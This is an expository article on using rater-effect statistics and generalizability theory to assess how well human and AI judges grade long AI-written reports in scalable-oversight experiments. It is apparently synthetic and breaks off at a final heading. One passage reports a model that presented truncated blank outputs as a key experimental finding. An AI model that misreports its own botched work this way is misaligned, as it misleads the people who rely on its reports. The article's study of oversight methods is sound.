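# Educational measurement methods for rater effects in graded scoring of AI work

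## Why judges of long AI work need graded scores

Educational measurement is a field of statistics and psychology that studies how to score what people know and can do. Much of it concerns work with no answer key. When someone grades an essay on a scale, the grade depends on the reader as well as the essay. A systematic pattern that comes from the reader is called a *rater effect*. Researchers have spent more than a century learning to estimate, correct for and reduce these effects, nearly always in school and professional examinations. Long AI-written reports pose a similar problem, made harder because the people available to grade them often don't know the subject well.

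Suppose a non-specialist gives a thirty-page AI-written review of the evidence on a drug 7 out of 10, and a pharmacologist gives it 5. Perhaps the non-specialist is more lenient and would score any review two points higher than the pharmacologist would. Perhaps the review misreports a trial and only the pharmacologist noticed. Or perhaps they noticed the same things but applied different standards. The pharmacologist may consider a review without dosing data seriously incomplete, while the non-specialist wanted a clear summary and got one.

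The remedy depends on why the two grades differ. Subtracting two points corrects for leniency but not for a missed trial. A single pair of grades fits all these explanations equally well, and only more grades can separate them. A lenient judge would score about two points higher than the pharmacologist on every review. A judge who misses errors would agree with the pharmacologist on sound reviews but not on faulty ones. If the two disagreed about standards, their grades would differ mainly on the criterion in dispute.

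### Oversight experiments and their answer keys

An oversight experiment tests how well judges, whether people or AI models, evaluate AI output that they could not easily produce or check themselves. The worry is that developers will need to train and trust AI systems that are better at a task than anyone supervising them. One common design is *sandwiching*, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. It uses an AI model that knows more about a subject than the judges but less than a group of specialists. The experimenters give the judges a *protocol*, meaning a procedure plus any help that comes with it, such as an AI-written critique. The specialists take no part until the end, when the experimenters use their verdicts to assess how well the judges did.

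Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an early version in 2022, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants talked with an unreliable chatbot and answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions across dozens of subjects, and QuALITY, a reading test on long passages. Humans working with the model scored higher than either the humans or the model alone. The experiment didn't need specialists to judge the answers because they could be checked against an answer key.

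The key also let other people take the success apart. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, went back to the data and found that on MMLU the assisted participants were less likely to be right when they had gone beyond one turn of conversation. That fits a modest strategy: answer for yourself if you know, and otherwise take the model's word for it. Such a strategy can beat both parties without anyone evaluating an argument, and it should stop paying once models know whatever their judges know. (Harder questions presumably drew longer conversations too, so the pattern is suggestive and no more.)

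Their second experiment comes closer to long work. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom. Over several weeks, each worked through 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants first set a slider to show how probable they thought each option was. They then read a long-form answer from GPT-4 arguing for one option, knowing that these answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". The actual rate was 75%. They set the slider again, did about twenty minutes of online research without AI tools, and set it a last time. A randomly chosen half also received a list of AI-written research questions to help them check the answer.

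The lists didn't help. Participants who had them got 73% of the questions right, against 74% for those who didn't, a difference well within chance. More worryingly, participants were on average surer of the AI's answer after doing the research than after merely reading the answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was somewhat informative. The pattern persisted in a second wave of participants, who earned a $15 bonus for almost every question they got right.

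Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, with people treating evidence for any of the AI's claims as evidence for its conclusion. That seems plausible, but the design doesn't quite establish it. No randomised group did the same research before seeing the AI's answer, and a wrong answer made of mostly true statements will lead even an unbiased searcher to pages that support it.

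A side group of ten people, who worked with web search and no AI answer, also averaged 73%, but their scores varied widely. Two scored about 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%. In the main experiment, the standard deviation of people's scores was only 4 to 6 percentage points, which is no more than luck alone could produce on 48 questions. People who rely on the same AI answers will get similar scores however good or bad they are at checking, so similar scores among judges don't show that the judges are skilled.

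The main limitation for studying long AI work is that participants never graded the long answers they read. They put a probability on option A or option B, and domain experts had already verified which was right.

### Grading without a key

A thirty-page report can't be marked simply right or wrong like a multiple-choice answer. It may make two hundred claims, most of them sound, several doubtful and one bad enough to invalidate the conclusion. It may also be accurate throughout and still be no use to the person who asked for it.

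Graders can still give such work a yes or a no. In the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with one from a paid professional and report the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent managed 2.5% when the benchmark came out, and the model Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. This share is the right measure of whether a client would accept the work, but yes-or-no verdicts are a poor way to compare judges. A near miss and a very bad deliverable both count as failures, and two judges who rank every project identically but set different pass marks will seem to disagree about the projects. Graded scores keep the ranking, which a researcher needs to tell a strict judge from a confused one.

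Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, grades long AI work by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compares six models' work on tasks from Epoch's own work with the standard Epoch expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's index of benchmark results. Benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, so a model that leads on them may still fail on a long piece of work.

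In an October edition of the exercise, six earlier models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including short research reports and research design, with one attempt per task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The score was the share of rubric items that the output met, and the leading models reached 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still call this a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every one of those tasks if a human had submitted it. They add that the 65% may consist largely of the easier items.

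One of their examples is a real case similar to the drug review. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the blank answers as a key finding about what those models can do. A reader who has run such experiments would see that the setup was botched, but one who hasn't would see an interesting, clearly presented result and may well give it a higher grade, which correcting for leniency would not fix.

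### Examiners met the problem first

In *The Statistics of Examinations* (1888), the economist and statistician Francis Edgeworth treated examination marks the way astronomers treat repeated sightings of a star. He took each mark to be a true value plus an error, and defined the true value as the average mark that a large body of competent examiners would give. In one of his trials, 28 examiners marked the same piece of Latin prose, and their marks ranged from 45 to 100. He estimated that only between a third and two thirds of the successful candidates in the big public examinations were safe, meaning they would still have passed under different but equally competent examiners.

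Edgeworth's definition is convenient, but it settles the disputed standard without justifying the choice. If half the examiners value elegance and the other half value grammar, the "true" mark is a compromise that reflects no examiner's standard. The definition also doesn't specify who counts as competent.

In 1912, Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent copies of two pupils' English examination papers to American high schools and got back usable marks from 142 teachers. The marks ran from 64 to 98 on one paper and from 50 to the high nineties on the other, when a typical pass was 75. To see whether teachers disagreed only because English is a matter of taste, they repeated the study in 1913 with a geometry paper. The spread was even wider, with 116 teachers giving marks from below 30 to above 90. Of these teachers, 47 passed the pupil and 69 failed them.

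Starch then tried to separate the causes, in an article in *Science* the same year. Schools differ in their standards, and so do teachers within a school. Teachers also give different weight to content and form, and nobody can reliably tell apart two papers of nearly equal merit. That list includes leniency and the disputed standard from the drug review, but not the missed error, because a geometry teacher knows more geometry than a first-year pupil. Sandwiching deliberately removes that advantage. This is the largest difference between the examiners' problem and the overseers' problem, and any method borrowed from examinations needs checking against it.

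### The common rater effects

Later researchers named the patterns that kept turning up.

- *Severity* is a judge's tendency to grade lower than other judges or than a reference; leniency is the opposite.
- *Central tendency* is overuse of the middle of the scale, so that good and bad works receive similar grades.
- *Halo* is the influence of a general impression on scores for criteria that the judge should consider separately, as when fluent prose lifts the score for accuracy.
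- *Drift* is a change over time in how the same judge, or successive versions of an AI judge, applies the scale.

A judge's standard can drift quickly. Schipper (2026), in *Eight reports, one bar*, describes judging eight submissions to a three-day research sprint on AI incidents, seven of them in one long evening and the last the next day. A script that Schipper had set up to keep the standard steady showed that the standard had slipped by three quarters of a level. This is an anecdote about one judge and a small set of submissions, but the task was close to what people do in an oversight experiment.

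A judge can show a strong rater effect and still be useful. Suppose experts give four reports 3, 5, 6 and 8. One judge gives them 5, 7, 8 and 10, and another gives all four 5.5. The first judge is two points too lenient every time, so subtracting two from each of its grades recovers the experts' grades. The second is off by only 1.5 points on average and matches the experts' mean exactly, but its grades don't show which reports are better. Only the first judge has *discrimination*, the ability to separate better works from worse ones whatever the overall severity. An experimenter who scored protocols by average distance from the expert grades would prefer the one that produced the second judge, even though that judge is useless.

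### Three groups of graders

Severity, halo and the rest can affect anyone who grades, but the damage depends on the grader's job in the experiment.

*Reference experts* supply the expert reference grade, which everyone else's grades are compared against. If a reference expert is unusually severe, every judge in the study looks lenient. Experts also disagree with one another, so the reference grade is itself an estimate. Epoch uses the employee standard as its reference, and Recchia and colleagues used the domain experts who verified the answers.

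*Judges under test* are the people or models whose judgment the experiment is about. Their grades are data on the judges and the protocol, not evidence of how good the AI's report was. Suppose judges with an AI critique give lower grades than judges without one. The critique may have helped them find errors, or it may have made them harsher about everything. Either effect would lower the average grade, so the average alone doesn't show which one occurred.

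*Automated graders* are AI models that score work in bulk, usually because expert hours are expensive. Using one in place of experts is a problem if the grader itself hasn't been tested. One person's severity on one report partly cancels another person's leniency, but a single model applies the same biases to thousands of reports, and running it more often doesn't average them out. Recchia and colleagues tried an automated checker that broke each long answer into separate facts, looked them up on the web and had a model weigh the results. It did no better than putting the original question to a model directly. Those were older models, but in the November tests at Epoch, Hong found that newer models preferred their own output to better human work.

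## How generalizability theory divides the variation in scores

How much a grader's biases matter depends on how large they are relative to the other sources of error in a grade. Classical test theory, the older statistics of reliability, can't measure these sources separately because it splits a score into a true value and a single error term. Generalizability theory divides that error by source. Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced it in 1963 and, with Harinder Nanda, presented it in full in 1972. *Educational Measurement* (2026), the field's main handbook, still treats it as one of three main frameworks for reliability.

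Generalizability theory treats a grade as a sample from the grades that could have been given with another judge, task or day. The average over all the conditions that the investigator would accept is the *universe score*. It is like Edgeworth's true mark, but averaged over tasks and days as well as judges, and it can be just as wrong if the acceptable judges share a mistake. The investigator has to specify which conditions are acceptable. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, gives the example of one investigator who accepts only college instructors with a PhD in English as judges and another who wants high school teachers. They would get different universe scores for the same essay, and neither would be wrong.

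### Splitting a table of grades

The investigator first chooses the *object of measurement*, which is what the study should distinguish between. This is usually the work or the person who produced it, but it can also be a protocol or, as in *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), an AI system. The investigator then identifies the *facets*, the features of the grading situation that can affect a score, such as judges, tasks and occasions. The next step, the *G study* (G for generalizability), is to collect grades, ideally in a *crossed* design where every judge grades every work, and use analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. These estimated amounts are called *variance components*.

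Suppose, as before, that the experts give four reports 3, 5, 6 and 8, and a lenient judge gives them 5, 7, 8 and 10. If we subtract each grader's average (5.5 for the experts and 7.5 for the judge), the two sets of grades become identical, so all of the disagreement is due to severity. The estimated variance components are 4.33 for reports, 2 for judges and 0 for the interaction between judge and report.

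Now replace the lenient judge with the one who gave every report 5.5. The averages match, so the analysis finds no difference in severity. But one grader separates the reports and the other doesn't, so the interaction component is 2.17 and the report component falls to 0. That zero may look odd when the experts clearly did tell the reports apart. With two graders, though, the report component is just the covariance between their grades, and a constant doesn't covary with anything. (The judge component comes out at −0.54, which is impossible for a variance. Small samples often produce such values, and analysts normally set them to zero.)

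Adding tasks makes a three-way table. With *p* for persons, *t* for tasks and *j* for judges, the variance of a single grade is the sum of seven components:

σ²(X) = σ²(p) + σ²(t) + σ²(j) + σ²(pt) + σ²(pj) + σ²(tj) + σ²(ptj)

The single-letter terms measure how much persons differ in average performance, tasks in difficulty, and judges in strictness. The two-letter terms measure changes in order, so a large σ²(pj) means that the judges rank the persons differently. The last term is a residual that combines the three-way interaction with the effects of everything the study didn't record.

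### The California science assessment

The standard illustration comes from a voluntary state science assessment in 1989–90. Pupils moved through five stations, spending about fifteen minutes at each. They worked out which materials conduct electricity, classified leaves, identified a rock, measured properties of water and tested lake water to find out why fish were dying. Three judges graded every written response from 0 to 4, using scoring guides that teams of teachers had written. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) analysed the grades of 120 pupils, and *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2000) used the results to explain the method.

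| Component | Estimate | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Person | .298 | 29% |
| Task | .092 | 9% |
| Judge | .003 | 0.3% |
| Person by task | .493 | 48% |
| Person by judge | .000 | 0% |
| Task by judge | .002 | 0.2% |
| Residual | .148 | 14% |

The judges were close to interchangeable, but pupils' performance varied between tasks. A pupil who did well on the task with rocks often did badly on the one with leaves, so a score from one station was a poor measure of the pupil's general ability in science.

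The next step is the *D study* (D for decision), which projects how reliable other designs would be. Each component shrinks in proportion to the number of conditions that the score averages over. With nₜ tasks and nⱼ judges, the error in ranking persons against one another, called *relative error*, has the variance

σ²(δ) = σ²(pt)/nₜ + σ²(pj)/nⱼ + σ²(ptj)/(nₜnⱼ)

*Absolute error* is the gap between a person's score and that person's universe score. It also includes the difficulty of the tasks and the severity of the judges:

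σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(t)/nₜ + σ²(j)/nⱼ + σ²(tj)/(nₜnⱼ)

Each kind of error has its own coefficient, which ranges from 0 to 1. The generalizability coefficient, Eρ², is σ²(p) / [σ²(p) + σ²(δ)]. The dependability coefficient, Φ, uses σ²(Δ) in place of σ²(δ). It can't be higher than Eρ², because σ²(Δ) is at least as large as σ²(δ).

For five tasks and three judges, the relative error is .493/5 + .148/15, or about .108, which makes the generalizability coefficient .298/(.298 + .108) = .73. For ten tasks and one judge, the error is .049 + .015 = .064, and the coefficient rises to .82. The corresponding dependability coefficients are .70 and .80. The ten-task design is therefore better on both coefficients, and it needs ten gradings per pupil instead of fifteen. Even with unlimited judges, the five-task design would reach a generalizability coefficient of only .75, because adding judges does not reduce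 the person-by-task term.

This pattern also appeared outside California. Across five data sets, including Marine riflemen and Navy machinists doing their jobs, Shavelson and colleagues found that the person-by-task interaction accounted for between 48% and 82% of the variance, while the components for judges were negligible. Reaching a coefficient of about .80 would have required 15 tasks in mathematics and 35 for the riflemen.

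### When severity counts as error

If every judge grades every work and only the ranking matters, severity does no harm, because a strict judge lowers all the works' grades equally. Severity matters when someone compares a grade with a fixed standard, as Epoch does when it asks whether a model's output would be acceptable from an employee. The relevant error is then absolute, and one strict judge can fail work that most judges would pass.

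Judge severity also affects rankings when different judges grade different works, since a report may rank below another only because it went to a harsher judge. In that design the severity component becomes part of relative error, which for works *w* is [σ²(j) + σ²(wj)]/nⱼ. Oversight experiments will often use this design because few people can read forty long reports. A coefficient from a small crossed pilot would then be too high unless the experimenter recalculates it for the design in use.

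The investigator must also decide whether a facet is *random*, meaning that the conditions in the study represent others like them, or *fixed*, meaning that no others are of interest. In Brennan's module, the same grades from a hypothetical writing test with three prompts and two judges give a coefficient of .74 if the prompts are random and .88 if they are fixed. The second coefficient is higher because it applies only to performance on those three prompts.

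The usual correlation between two judges implicitly treats the task as fixed. Both judges read the same responses to one task, so person-by-task variance counts as true difference. With the California components, that correlation is about .84, whereas a score from one judge on one task has a coefficient of only .32 as a measure of the pupil. Both figures are correct, but the .84 applies when the task is fixed, as it is when judging whether a particular report is good. To find out whether the AI system that wrote the report generally writes good ones, an experimenter needs more tasks.

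An AI judge can also be treated as either fixed or random. An experimenter who plans to use one model for all the scoring may treat it as fixed, which by definition removes its severity from the error. This is harmless when the scores are used only to rank work, but when they are used to decide whether work meets a human standard, it hides the effect of the judge's severity.

### Was it the task or the day?

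In 1997 Cronbach, Robert Linn, Brennan and Edward Haertel pointed out that the usual interpretation of a large person-by-task component might be wrong, because pupils typically did each task only once. A pupil who failed the rocks task might be weak on rocks, or might have done badly on that occasion and would have managed it the following week. The person-by-task component then includes both kinds of variation.

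Shavelson and colleagues had one small data set that could separate the person-by-task interaction from the three-way interaction of person, task and occasion. In it, 26 pupils did two science tasks in May and again in October. The person-by-task interaction accounted for 32% of the variance and the three-way interaction for 59%. In a later reanalysis, *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, the same researchers accepted the criticism and attributed the apparent task problem to both interactions. The distinction matters in practice because sorting tasks into similar groups and sampling from each helps if pupils are good at some kinds of task and bad at others, but not if they are simply erratic.

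The same ambiguity arises when an AI system attempts each task only once, as in Epoch's exercise. Unlike a pupil, a model can repeat a task with no memory of the last attempt. The day of the grading is a separate facet, and Brennan notes that very few studies of performance assessments include more than one occasion of any kind.

### Twelve AI judges and 2,377 essays

The California judges were trained teachers with a detailed guide. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) applied the same kind of analysis to AI models grading student essays. The sample included 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on eight prompts. ENEM essays get up to 200 points on each of five competencies, for a maximum of 1,000. The other 1,400 essays were in English and came from a public collection called ASAP, with 350 on each of four prompts. Two trained people had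 already graded each of these.

The judges were twelve models: six versions of Claude, three of Amazon's Nova, two of Meta's Llama and one Qwen model, all older than the current leaders. Each was meant to grade all 2,377 essays three times from a written rubric, but the provider cut off access to one Claude model partway through, so the English essays had eleven judges. Sunkavalli ran the models at a setting that lets answers vary between runs and capped the answers at 100 tokens, so the models couldn't reason before giving a grade. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses before collecting the data. The study cost about $460. Hiring twelve people to do the same grading would cost more and probably wouldn't be feasible.

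For the total score on the Portuguese essays, the components were as follows.

| Component | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 836 | 3.5% |
| Essay, within a prompt | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Judge | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge by prompt | 245 | 1.0% |
| Judge by essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Replication | 1,877 | 7.8% |

A D study uses these variance components. If the essays all answer one prompt and a single judge grades each of them once, the relative error is 3,471 + 1,877, so the coefficient is 13,716/19,064, or about .72. The absolute error also includes the judge and judge-by-prompt components, which lowers the coefficient to .59. The table below shows the results for this design and for two designs that use three model calls per essay.

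| Design | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one grading | .72 | .59 |
| One judge, three gradings | .77 | .62 |
| Three judges, one grading each | .88 | .81 |

For the same number of calls, asking three different models reduces error much more than asking one model three times. On the absolute scale, the standard error falls from 98 points with one judge to 57 with three. The three-judge row assumes that the judges are random draws from a population like Sunkavalli's panel. Half of that panel came from one company, and three models from the same family might share more of their errors than the calculation allows for.

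Sunkavalli also reports a coefficient, φ(k), that reaches .80 with a single grading for nine of the twelve judges. φ(k) counts only replication as error, so it measures whether a judge would repeat its own grade and leaves out severity and disagreement with other judges. The .80 is therefore not a better result than .59. Much of the replication noise came from the chosen temperature setting.

The object of measurement is the pupil in the California table and the essay in Sunkavalli's. The two can be compared by treating each pupil's response to a given task as a work, which makes the variance between works .298 + .493 = .791. One trained teacher then has a coefficient of about .84 for both relative and absolute decisions, while one AI judge has .72 for relative decisions and .59 for absolute ones. Differences in severity therefore lower the absolute coefficient substantially for AI judges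 but hardly at all for teachers.

Training may explain part of that gap. Sunkavalli gave the models a rubric but no graded examples, which is roughly how an untrained person would start. On the English essays, the standard deviation of severity among the AI judges was 8 to 15 times the estimate from the trained human pair. The exact ratio is uncertain because the pair is only two people, but the difference is large on all four prompts.

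### A Chinese exam with human and AI judges

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) uses 120 pieces of writing by 30 American college students of Mandarin, who each wrote two stories and two emails for AP Chinese exam tasks. Two experienced AP raters and seven models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, graded the pieces from 0 to 6. Each model received the prompt, the rubric and sample answers at several score levels.

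With two tasks of each type and two judges, the generalizability coefficient was .81 for the humans and .71 for the models. Severity doesn't explain the gap, because this coefficient excludes it. Differences in severity on a given task were also similar in size, at roughly 10% to 14% of total variance for the models and 9% to 13% for the humans. The two groups differed more in the components where judges order the students differently, including the residual. These components made up 40% of the variance for the models on stories and 30% on emails, compared with 18% and 12% for the humans, and correcting for severity would not reduce them.

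Severity is the largest judge component in one study, and disagreement about particular students is the largest in the other. The scales, languages and models differ too much to say why. The human estimates come from a single pair of people, and a different pair could easily have given a severity component several times larger or smaller, so the comparison is weak evidence that the sample answers aligned the models' standards.

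In the same data, graders look much more reliable when the task is treated as fixed. For the models grading emails, the coefficient for one judge and one task was .65 with the task fixed and .29 with it random. For the humans, it fell from .85 to .54. Song and colleagues also tried mixed panels and found that one human with two models was more reliable than three models. For emails, however, adding a second model to a panel of one human and one model lowered reliability, because their plain average then gave the models two thirds of the weight.

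Studies of short AI output also support varying the judge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed three AI judges deciding whether chatbot responses were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, the interaction of judge with response for 16.7%, and the wording of the prompt on its own for under 0.5%. These are shares of the uncertainty in the benchmark's average, so they aren't comparable with Sunkavalli's percentages for a single grade. Messing's D study found that using three judges and three prompt wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running every combination, with eight repetitions, cost 120 times as much and gained only another 5%. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter* (2026) compared prompts, scales and models on short rating and classification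 tasks, and the model was again the dominant source of variance.

### Why trained judges add so little variance

Brennan attributes the tiny judge components in California to well-defined scoring guides and well-trained judges. All the pupils did the same five tasks and wrote their answers in a set format, sometimes by filling in a table. A guide for such a task can describe in advance what a competent answer contains, so the judge mostly has to recognise it. Training can settle the remaining doubtful cases because the same ones recur. Many examination programmes also call in a third judge when two differ by more than a point, which makes the final grades look more consistent than the original ones.

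These results don't generalize to all human judges. Starch and Elliott's teachers, who disagreed widely, had neither training nor an agreed guide. A case closer to long AI work is Vermont, which began grading portfolios of pupils' writing in the early 1990s, with pupils and teachers choosing the pieces. The reliability of the portfolio grades ranged from .28 to .57 depending on the criterion, compared with .67 to .75 for the state's uniform writing test (Education Week, 1992). *The evolution of a portfolio program* (Koretz, Stecher and colleagues, 1994) found the same problem a year later and suggested the diversity of the tasks as one cause. A guide that has to cover a poem, a letter and a book review can't list what each should contain, so it uses words like "purpose" and "detail", which each judge has to interpret for the piece at hand.

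A guide for long AI reports on varied subjects would have the same difficulty. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark of long expert-level reports, offers some direct evidence, though from AI judges. It reports the intraclass correlation among five models, which for a single judge is the same quantity as Φ. When the models gave only an overall grade, the figure was .48. Adding general dimensions of quality lowered it to .37. Adding guidance that experts had written for the particular task raised it to .56, and the coefficient for the average of all five judges was then .87. The models seem to have found more to disagree about in the general criteria, and to have learned from the specific guidance what to look for.

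Human experts also disagree about such reports, and differences in severity can't fully explain why. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written reports, and any two of them picked the same report 71.4% of the time. A harsh judge who dislikes both reports can still say which is better, so comparisons mostly cancel out severity. The remaining disagreement belongs to the judge-by-work component. Experts agreed more often on law and science than on arts and daily life, as we would expect if they share a standard for some topics but not others.

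The worst result comes from *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), in which experts graded AI-written research plans and their intraclass correlation for overall quality was negative. The paper lists poor calibration, real ambiguity in the plans, and similar quality across the plans as possible reasons. Similar quality would make the coefficient low even with careful judges, because every coefficient here has the variance among works in its numerator. If reports from similar models differ by only half a point, a half-point error is as large as the difference between them, but the same error would hardly matter in a set that ran from terrible to excellent. An experimenter should therefore report the variance components or the standard error in grade points next to any coefficient. A coefficient from a pilot that mixed good reports with deliberately bad ones will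 be too high for a study where all the reports are decent.

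## Measuring judges and protocols instead of works

Oversight experiments compare judges, or the protocols they use, so differences between the works interfere with the comparison, just as differences between judges do in a school examination meant to compare pupils. A judge given eight reports with glaring errors will seem better at finding errors than a judge given eight reports with subtle ones.

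### The symmetry principle

Generalizability theory can measure judges or protocols instead of works without new mathematics. Its early users nearly always measured persons, but in 1976 Jean Cardinet, Yvan Tourneur and Linda Allal pointed out that analysis of variance treats all facets alike. By their *symmetry principle*, an investigator can make any facet the object of measurement. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, describe the four stages into which Cardinet's group divided a study: collecting the data, estimating the variance components, naming the object of measurement, and looking for a better design. Because the investigator names the object only at the third stage, one set of grades can serve several purposes.

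In the grades that Sunkavalli's AI judges gave to Brazilian practice essays, the judge component of 4,048 counts as error when the essays are being measured, but it is the variance of interest when the judges are being measured. If all the judges grade the same 20 essays on one prompt, the error variance of a judge's average is 245 for the judge-by-prompt interaction, plus (3,471 + 1,877)/20 for disagreement about particular essays and replication noise, for a total of 512. The coefficient is then 4,048/(4,048 + 512) = .89. If each judge grades a different 20 essays, differences in quality between the sets add 13,716/20 to the error, and the coefficient drops to .77.

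A judge's universe score here is the average grade that the judge would give. Twenty essays are therefore enough to separate strict judges from lenient ones, but the grades don't show which judges are right. To compare judges' skill, an experimenter has to fill the table with a measure of it instead, such as the distance between each grade and the expert reference grade, or the share of planted errors that the judge found. The rest of the analysis stays the same.

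Protocols can also be the object of measurement. Bambanota Mokonzi (2003), in *Le modèle de la généralisabilité*, works through an invented study with the same structure as many oversight experiments. To compare two language groups, ten adults from each answer five questions in mental arithmetic. Each adult belongs to one group, just as a judge in a two-arm experiment usually belongs to one arm. The coefficient for a relative comparison is .65, and 81% of the error comes from differences between adults in the same group. Doubling the number of questions raises the coefficient only to .67, while increasing each group from ten adults to fifteen raises it to .73. Given Bambanota Mokonzi's variance components, no number of questions would raise the coefficient above .70 with ten adults per group.

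Treating the twenty adults as fixed would raise the coefficient to .96, but the result would apply only to those twenty people. Anyone who tests a protocol on ten judges and wants to recommend it to others faces the same choice.

### Why more questions can't replace a second judge

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Atul Anand treats 42 AI systems as the objects of measurement, made up of 14 models with three prompt configurations each. The systems answered questions from four collections, including MT-Bench, a set of two-turn chat questions. Nine AI judges each graded every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5, giving about 350,000 judgments.

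With *s* for systems, *i* for items (the questions), *j* for judges and *r* for repetitions, the relative error variance of a system's average is

σ²(δ) = σ²(si)/nᵢ + σ²(sj)/nⱼ + σ²(sij)/(nᵢnⱼ) + σ²(e)/(nᵢnⱼnᵣ)

The error variance for comparing systems excludes the judge component σ²(j), because the same judges score every system. It includes the system-by-judge component σ²(sj), which measures how much individual judges favour particular systems. A judge that favours long answers will overrate a long-winded system on every question, so adding questions doesn't reduce this error.

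The algebra follows directly. Set nⱼ to 1 and let nᵢ grow without limit. Every term with nᵢ in its denominator goes to zero, and σ²(sj) stays where it was. The generalizability coefficient therefore approaches

σ²(s) / [σ²(s) + σ²(sj)]

and can't go higher. On MT-Bench the system component was .044, and the system-by-judge component works out at about .029. One judge reached a coefficient of .46 with 30 questions, and the ceiling is .600. The usual response to a noisy benchmark is to add questions, which can close the gap between .46 and .600 but do nothing beyond it.

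Anand added three of the nine judges to test the method: a deliberately weak model, an outdated model of the kind typically used in published work, and a duplicate of another judge reached through a different provider. With only the six current models, the ceiling rises to .798 for the same questions and answers, because these judges agree more about which systems are better. The system component is effectively the average covariance between judges, so a judge that ranks the systems differently from the others lowers the numerator and raises the interaction in the denominator. Without the three added judges, the ratio of the interaction to the system component falls from .67 to .25, and the number of judges needed for a coefficient of .80 with 30 questions falls from 25 to 5.

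The 95% interval for .798 runs from .68 to .87, so its falling just short of .80 means little. Any panel whose members rank the systems differently has a ceiling, but its level depends on which judges the investigator counts as acceptable and how they grade. On matched material, switching from a generic rubric to MT-Bench's own instructions, with a ten-point scale and some reference answers, raised the ceiling from .62 to .80. When four judges instead compared each system's answer with a baseline model's, they hardly disagreed about the systems and the ceiling reached .986.

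Human judges also have a ceiling, and it may be lower than that of AI judges. Anand reanalysed an older collection of grades for 16 summarisation systems. The ratio of judge-by-system variance to system variance was .34 for experts, .67 for crowd workers and .07 to .13 for AI judges, which implies single-judge ceilings of about .75, .60 and .88 to .93. These figures cover one dimension of one dated task, and agreement among AI judges doesn't make them correct. Still, replacing an AI judge with a single expert may not solve the problem. The problem may well be worse for long reports, because two judges can attend to entirely different parts of the same work.

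### Two protocols with different judges

Now suppose that one arm of an experiment reads reports unaided and the other reads them with an AI critique. Different judges work in each arm, so statisticians call the judges *nested* within protocols. Both arms read the same reports. With *a* for arm, *w* for work, *n* judges per arm and *m* works, the difference between the two average grades has the error variance

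2 × [σ²(j)/n + σ²(aw)/m + σ²(jw)/(nm)]

Sharing the works removes their overall quality from the comparison. The works still contribute σ²(aw), the extent to which the critique matters more for some reports than for others, and σ²(jw), the judges' disagreement about particular reports, which includes replication noise. Judge severity no longer cancels, because the arms don't share judges. It contributes σ²(j)/n, which doesn't depend on *m*.

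If judges vary in severity as much as they did in the essay study, where the severity variance was 4,048 on a scale of 0 to 1,000, then with five judges per arm, severity alone adds 2 × 4,048/5 = 1,619 to the error variance of the difference between arms, a standard error of about 40 points. Even if the critique did nothing, the arms would routinely differ by that much because one happened to get the stricter judges. With so few judges, a protocol would have to move grades by nearly 130 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% level.

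Adding the essay study's figures for disagreement and replication noise gives the following standard errors. They leave out the small judge-by-prompt term and σ²(aw), which we can't estimate from a study with only one protocol.

| Judges per arm | Works | Gradings per arm | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 42 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 40 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 29 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 13 |

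Two of these designs use a thousand gradings per arm, but one is three times as precise as the other. Adding works beyond the first 20 improves precision very little. The figure of 4,048 is only an illustration, because it comes from AI models grading student essays, and people grading long AI reports could differ in severity by more or less. Whatever its value, the severity term does not depend on *m*.

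If the experimenter with five judges and 200 works treats the thousand gradings in each arm as independent, the calculated standard error is about 4 points instead of 40, even after adjusting for the quality of the works. Almost any difference in severity between the arms would then look like an effect of the protocol. This is the same error as declaring the judges fixed, but the experimenter may not notice it.

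Nested designs are fine when judges are plentiful or similar. Recchia and colleagues had about 53 people per arm, whose scores varied so little that the difference between arms had a standard error of about one percentage point. The study also measured the share of correct answers, which a person's severity does not directly affect. A study that averages grades on long reports has neither advantage when only a handful of qualified readers is available.

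### When every judge uses both protocols

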